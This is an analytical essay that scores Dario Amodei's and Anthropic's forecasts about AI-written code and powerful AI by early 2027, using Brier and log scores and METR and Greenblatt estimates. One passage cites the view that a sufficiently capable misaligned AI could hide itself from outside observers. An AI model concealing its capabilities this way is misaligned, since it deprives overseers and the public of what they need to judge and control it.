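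Activity on GitHub, the platform that hosts most of the world's software, makes the guess plausible. Anthropic cites about one billion commits, or saved sets of changes, in 2025 and 275 million a week by mid-2026, a rate of about 14 billion a year. If people still made a billion commits a year by hand, they would account for only 7% of the total. The calculation is crude because commits vary enormously in size and older kinds of automation make them too. It also covers all the code that AI produces, whether or not anyone uses it, which is how Gruber could put the whole industry above 90% in March 2026 while Anthropic's stricter count of its own merged code was lower.

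### Verdicts and scores

| Whose code | 90% by 10 September 2025 | "May" be essentially all by 10 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (merged code) | Missed, at about half in October 2025 | Not reached, with a count of more than 80% in May 2026; too hedged to score |
| All software | Missed by a wide margin | Probably not reached, though 90% is plausible; too hedged to score |

The six-month claim could be true only if it is limited to Anthropic and counts throwaway scripts. Even then it is uncertain, because nobody has published a measurement of Anthropic's share with those scripts included for September 2025.

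Amodei gave no probability, so scoring the miss requires assuming one. Greenblatt read the forecast as a 65% chance of reaching 90% within six months. On that reading, Amodei's Brier score is (0.65 − 0)² = 0.42, where lower is better. A sceptic who gave a miss an 80% chance scores 0.04. On the log score, the sceptic leads by log₂(0.80/0.35), or about 1.2 bits, because Amodei's implied chance of a miss was 35%. Greenblatt's own figure of a little over one bit implies that he would have given a miss slightly more than a 70% chance. He did predict a miss, but he worked out that probability only afterwards.

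This sceptic stays ahead of Amodei on any reasonable reading of his sentence, but the size of the lead depends on how much confidence "I think" expresses. If it means 50%, Amodei's Brier score improves to 0.25 and the sceptic's lead shrinks to 0.7 bits. If it means 80%, the score is 0.64 and the lead is two bits.

A sceptic who doubted the whole trend would have done worse than Amodei. Suppose someone in March 2025 gave a 35% chance that Claude would write 90% of Anthropic's code by September 2026. Amodei gave no figure for that date, but if he thought it 65% likely within six months, he would presumably have given it something like 95% within eighteen. He would then score better than the sceptic by log₂(0.95/0.35), or about 1.4 bits, which is slightly more than he lost on the original deadline. Mowshowitz's defence, that Amodei was less wrong than people who expected little from AI coding,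 holds against such a sceptic but not against Greenblatt, who expected the same change to come a few months later.

### Why the share of lines says little about productivity

Even if AI had written 90% of code on schedule, the figure would have overstated its effect on engineers' work. If an engineer types 100 lines a day and then asks Claude for another 900 lines of charts and small tools that nobody needed enough to build before, AI writes 90% of the code, but the engineer's original work takes just as long. Greenblatt made this point about low-value code that is easy to produce, and added that employees of an AI company may use its product as much as possible just to learn about it.

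Engineers also do much besides writing code. If coding takes 40% of the working week and AI does 90% of it instantly, the same work takes 64% of a week, and output rises by a factor of about 1.6, far less than the tenfold gain that "90%" might suggest. Greenblatt guessed that the real gain would be less than twofold. One commenter on his post objected that good engineers are responsible for the quality of whatever they merge; the commenter would have been surprised by a gain of less than fourfold.

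Anthropic's own estimates vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In February 2026 Amodei told Patel that coding models gave a total speed-up of perhaps 15 to 20%, up from about 5% in August 2025, just before his forecast's deadline. He said the 5% level "doesn't register". In a March poll of 130 of the company's research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with its latest model as they would with no AI. The institute thought the true figure was somewhat lower. Patel had pointed out to Amodei that people are poor judges of this, citing a study in which experienced developers felt faster with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself in that way.

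Line counts have since become even harder to interpret. Anthropic said the eightfold rise in merged code per engineer was "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. For the following quarter, July to September 2026, Europa Press reported that the company put average daily code per engineer at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Engineers are very unlikely to have become five times as productive in three months. The two figures also may not be strictly comparable, since a few people running many agents could raise the average without changing what the typical engineer does.

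People also have to check this code. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026), in *How employment is changing at Anthropic*, found that human attention now limits what the company gets from its agents. In August, the agents' interactive working hours outnumbered employees' by six to one. Even non-technical staff would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce.

### Can AI do the whole job of a software engineer?

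Amodei's Davos forecast avoids most of these problems, because a model that does an engineer's whole job must also do the testing and repairs. The forecast period ends in January 2027, and whether the evidence so far supports the forecast depends on what the job includes.

Claude now does much of the work. By May 2026 it succeeded in 76% of Anthropic's most open-ended coding sessions, up 50 percentage points in six months, though another copy of Claude judged success. In one case it took about two hours to find the obscure setting that was crashing tens of thousands of training jobs and confirm the fix, which Anthropic estimated would normally take two to three days.

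Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. It found that in a typical session the user made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the decisions about how to carry them out. In September 2026 the company said Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*), which is well short of "most". The figure probably understates how much engineering Claude could do alone, because research and development includes choosing which experiments are worth running, which is not part of an ordinary software engineer's job.

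When Patel suggested that engineers also write long memos about their grand vision, Amodei replied that vision is the company's job and that software engineering covers things like design documents. If the job is mostly building, testing and fixing what someone else has asked for, Claude may already do most of it at Anthropic, and the forecast could come true on time there. If the job includes deciding what to build, the forecast is on track to fail in January, although his estimate to Patel of one to two years for end-to-end coding runs until February 2028.

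## Powerful AI by early 2027: how hedged wording changes the score

Amodei's largest forecast builds on his forecast about code. He expects AI that can do engineering to help developers build better AI faster, until they have powerful AI, which he also calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". By his definition, such a system could prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch, at 10 to 100 times human speed. He and Anthropic have worded this forecast differently almost every time, so the verdict depends heavily on which version people score.

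### How the wording changed

The earliest version comes from an August 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Greenblatt collected the October 2024 and March 2025 versions in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, which he published in November 2025. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.)

| Date and place | Wording | Dates implied | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
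| August 2023, podcast | "two or three years", for AI like "a generally well educated human" | August 2025 to August 2026 | A lower level of ability |
| October 2024, essay | "could come as early as 2026", or take "much longer" | 2026 at the earliest | First date for powerful AI |
| January 2025, Davos | Two to three years (paraphrase) | January 2027 to January 2028 | Harder, with a latest date |
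| March 2025, Anthropic announcement | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Late 2026 to early 2027 | Harder and earlier |
| January 2026, essay | "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or "considerably further out" | January 2027 at the earliest | Softer and later |
| February 2026, podcast | "more like a 50/50 thing", for one to two or perhaps three years | February 2027 to February 2029 | Later, with a probability |
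| June 2026, essay | "likely", if scaling laws continue for "only a year or two longer" | June 2027 to June 2028 | Harder, but conditional |
| September 2026, essay | A slowdown might buy "an extra year or two" before "critical levels of capability" | None | No date |

Anthropic worded the claim most confidently in March 2025, when it announced its recommendations for the US government's AI plan. The company attributed "we expect" to Amodei's 2024 essay, but he had written only that powerful AI could come that early. In the document it sent to the White House's science office, Anthropic wrote more cautiously that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". But it also told the government that powerful AI "will be built during this Administration", which ends in January 2029. Greenblatt read that sentence as implying a probability of perhaps 80%.

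Amodei later made the same mistake about his own essay, which had given 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI, not the most likely one. In February 2026 he told Patel he had written that it would arrive in "2026, maybe 2027", and called this a hunch that could be off by a year or two.

Amodei's January 2026 essay contains both firm and hedged versions of the forecast. He wrote that AI might not advance nearly as fast as he imagined and that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He also wrote that if the trend continued, AI would surpass people at essentially everything within a few years at most. In a passage quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he called it "very likely" that the critical period for building the country of geniuses would fall within the next several years. Axios described his view as a "strong belief" that the country of geniuses would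 arrive within a year or two.

### Is the date receding?

Amodei said "two or three years" in 2023 and two to three years again in 2025, but the two statements describe different levels of ability, so they don't show him postponing the same forecast. In 2023 he meant a system that could pass for an educated person in an hour's conversation. He added that this might not be the level at which AI could take over most AI research or change how the economy works.

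Amodei did give a loose date for the higher levels in the same interview. He listed several thresholds, including AI taking over research from humans and AI matching the average person's economic productivity, and said he suspected all of them would come "within a few years". If "a few" means three to five, the deadline falls between August 2026 and August 2028.

The charge is stronger against the statements made since 2025, which all concern powerful AI. The midpoint of the Davos window was July 2027. By June 2026, seventeen months later, the midpoint had slipped five months to December 2027. If the date had always stayed equally far away, it would have slipped seventeen months. Anthropic's March 2025 window was centred on about January 2027, and from that date the midpoint slipped eleven months in fifteen. The forecast therefore recedes faster when measured from the company's announcement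 than from Davos.

Amodei has not pointed out these shifts. In January 2026 he introduced his "1–2 years" estimate with the words "As I wrote in *Machines of Loving Grace*", although that essay was fifteen months old and his earliest date had since moved from 2026 to 2027. His outer limit has also moved later. In February 2025 he wrote that AI would resemble a new country of highly intelligent people "almost certainly no later than 2030". A year later he put the chance of this happening within ten years at 90%, though he also told Patel he had "very high conviction" that it would take only a few years.

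### Greenblatt's test

Nobody can resolve "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" as it stands, so Greenblatt worked out what AI that fitted Amodei's description would be able to automate:

- all or virtually all AI research and development, at a pace at least comparable to what human researchers achieve;
- all or virtually all of the scientific research that can be done remotely, at any given company in most of the relevant fields;
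- the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

He would call the forecast clearly false if AI obviously could do none of these at the start of July 2027. This test is generous, since "early 2027" would normally end sooner. AI would also pass if it had the ability but there were too few chips to replace everyone at once. But if AI could automate AI research and not biology, the forecast would not be clearly false under this test, even though AI would fall short of Amodei's definition, which covers most fields.

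A company might also delay the verdict on the forecast by keeping such a system to itself. Amodei told Patel that everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed. Mowshowitz answers in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei* that a company could hide it, or a sufficiently capable and misaligned AI could hide itself.

Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because it would require progress far above the existing trend. Extending METR's measurements to the end of 2026, he projected that AI would complete 16-hour software tasks half the time and three-hour tasks 80% of the time. He doubted that AI's help with research would close the gap soon enough. He estimated that making engineers effectively ten times faster might speed up AI progress by only about 70%. He also thought that one to four years might pass between automating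 engineering and reaching powerful AI.

Anthropic had published no intermediate predictions apart from those about code, so Greenblatt constructed some. He started from the *AI 2027* scenario, judged that real progress was about four months behind it, and compressed the scenario's remaining 27 months into 17 so that powerful AI would arrive in March 2027. On this schedule, by September 2026 AI would usually complete engineering tasks that take people many months, and research engineers would be about five times as productive. By December AI would do virtually all research engineering. Greenblatt himself expected that by December AI would only complete most day-long tasks and make engineers about 1.75 times as productive.

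These milestones are Greenblatt's, and Anthropic never endorsed them. He assumed fairly smooth progress, so a sudden breakthrough could still produce powerful AI after every milestone had been missed.

### The milestones and the evidence from late 2026

Progress in 2026 has been faster than Greenblatt expected in some respects, but well short of his schedule for powerful AI. In January, Amodei cited METR's finding that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete four-hour tasks about half the time. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its list of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. It warned that its tasks cannot reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours. If the model's time horizon was near 16 hours, AI reached Greenblatt's figure for the end of 2026 about seven months early.

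That is still far from tasks lasting many months. Greenblatt halves METR's figures to estimate performance on engineering inside an AI company, so 16 hours becomes 8, or one working day. If "many months" means three, or about 500 working hours, AI would need to double its task length six times between May and September. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, recent models have doubled their task length about every 3.5 months. Six doublings at that rate would take 21 months, until early 2028. Even then, AI might not be able to do an engineer's job, because METR's tasks are cleaner than real work and need less background knowledge.

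In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed, unaided, 46% of the tasks they were given from its own research that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The success rate was 25% for writing code that serves models to users. On Greenblatt's schedule, AI should usually have been able to build a complete, production-ready system of that kind by June. OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give the agents, whereas Greenblatt had a random sample in mind, but that can hardly explain the gap between tasks that take a few hours and a project that takes many months. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, about a year later than the schedule requires.

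Evidence from Google DeepMind supports the same conclusion. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that the lab had found no significant acceleration in its own progress, and that about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. A month later, according to The News International, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains. The two statements could both be true if the effect is recent, but neither indicates that the lab has automated its engineering.

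The best evidence for Amodei comes from Anthropic. METR staff spent eleven weeks there between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports their estimate that the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. On those figures, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is the effect Greenblatt had expected from making engineers ten times faster. He may have underestimated how much partial automation helps, although the two measures of progress differ.

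The estimate is uncertain. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. The estimate also mostly concerns tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

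Anthropic did not exaggerate when it said in a public document in August that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one leading indicator in the private version of the same document. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research in July.

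Even at 1.9 times the old rate, the seven months from December 2026 to July 2027 would produce only about as much progress as 13 months did before. By Anthropic's own count, Claude led only 26% of the company's AI research and development in September, while Greenblatt's schedule has AI doing virtually all research engineering by December and all AI research by February.

AI has clearly met one part of Amodei's definition, the ability to prove unsolved theorems. In May an OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie one unit apart. An AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, followed in November. These results are weaker evidence for the rest of the definition, because mathematicians can check a proof. Amodei told Patel that his remaining long-term doubt was about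 work that is hard to verify, such as planning a mission to Mars, making a fundamental discovery like the gene-editing tool CRISPR, or writing a novel.

Greenblatt has since moved towards expecting faster progress. In the 2025 post, he considered what he would predict if AI kept to the aggressive schedule through June 2026, with engineers about three times as productive and AI usually completing tasks that take several weeks. In that case, he would put the probability of powerful AI at about 15% by early 2027 and 50% by the start of 2031. He also said that if progress fell between his own forecast and the schedule, as it roughly did, he should shorten his timelines and Anthropic should probably lengthen its own.

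### What each reading would score

Greenblatt took Anthropic to mean about a 50% chance of powerful AI by early 2027, but noted that words like "could" suggest a figure nearer 25%. The table compares both readings with his own estimate of 6%.

| Probability by early 2027 | Brier score if it fails | Brier score if it succeeds | Log score against Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% ("we expect") | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.9 bits behind if it fails, 3.1 ahead if it succeeds |
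| 25% ("could") | 0.06 | 0.56 | 0.3 bits behind if it fails, 2.1 ahead if it succeeds |
| 6% (Greenblatt) | 0.004 | 0.88 | Not applicable |

Compared with Greenblatt's forecast, the 50% reading loses log₂(0.94/0.50) if powerful AI does not arrive and gains log₂(0.50/0.06) if it does. The possible gain is much larger than the possible loss because Greenblatt would have given the event so little chance. The 50% forecast has the better expected log score if the true chance is above about 23%, and the 25% forecast does if the true chance is above about 14%.

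A hedge improves a forecast's score if the forecast fails and worsens it if the forecast comes true, provided that everyone agrees beforehand what probability the wording stands for. Without that agreement, Amodei's defenders might cite the word "could" after a failure to claim a score of 0.06, or "we expect" after a success to claim 0.25, even though no single probability would earn both scores.

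"We expect" is hard to read as less than 50%, so 50% is the fair figure for Anthropic's announcement. Amodei's own figures from February 2026 work out to a much lower probability. He offered the "50/50" when Patel asked how soon an AI could match a video editor who had spent six months learning Patel's tastes, and he said the country of geniuses would be able to do that job. If he meant a 50% chance that it would arrive between one and two years later, spread evenly over that period, the chance of arrival before July 2027 is only about 19%. If the window runs to three years, the chance is about 9%, close to Greenblatt's original 6%. If powerful AI has not arrived by July 2027, that would therefore count against the company's announcement far more than against what Amodei told Patel.

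### How a slowdown would complicate the verdict

In 2023 Amodei named a deliberate slowdown, by companies or governments, as the main thing that could stop AI from reaching the level of an educated person on time. In 2026 he called for a slowdown himself, hoping it would buy "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, as quoted in PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026). If the industry did slow down that much, and powerful AI had not arrived by July 2027, he could reasonably say that his forecast had not been tested. If his warnings had helped cause the slowdown, counting the forecast as a miss would also penalize him for persuading people.

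Anthropic's March 2025 statement had no such condition, though, and adding one after a miss would excuse almost any result. A fairer rule would extend the deadline by the length of the actual delay. Anthropic's six-week postponement of its next training run would move the deadline from the start of July to mid-August 2027. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reports that the company has been developing AI faster than last year despite Amodei's appeal.

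### Why this record cannot establish calibration

If Amodei had given 50% to each of four unrelated events and two of them happened, he would look perfectly calibrated. But if events he gave 50% really happened only a quarter of the time, at least two of the four would still happen about 26% of the time. With 20 such forecasts, the chance of at least half coming true would be just over 1%. Amodei has made far fewer than 20 forecasts that anyone can score, and he attached probabilities to very few of them.

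His forecasts are also correlated, because powerful AI, the loss of entry-level jobs, end-to-end coding and a dangerous swarm of agents all depend on AI continuing to improve quickly. Several could come true together if it does, and most would fail together if progress stalls, so four successes would be little better evidence of calibration than one. The versions of the powerful-AI forecast overlap even more, since they all predict the same event. If powerful AI arrives in late 2027, the June 2026 version will have been right and the March 2025 version wrong, and counting only the successful version would reward Amodei for moving the date.
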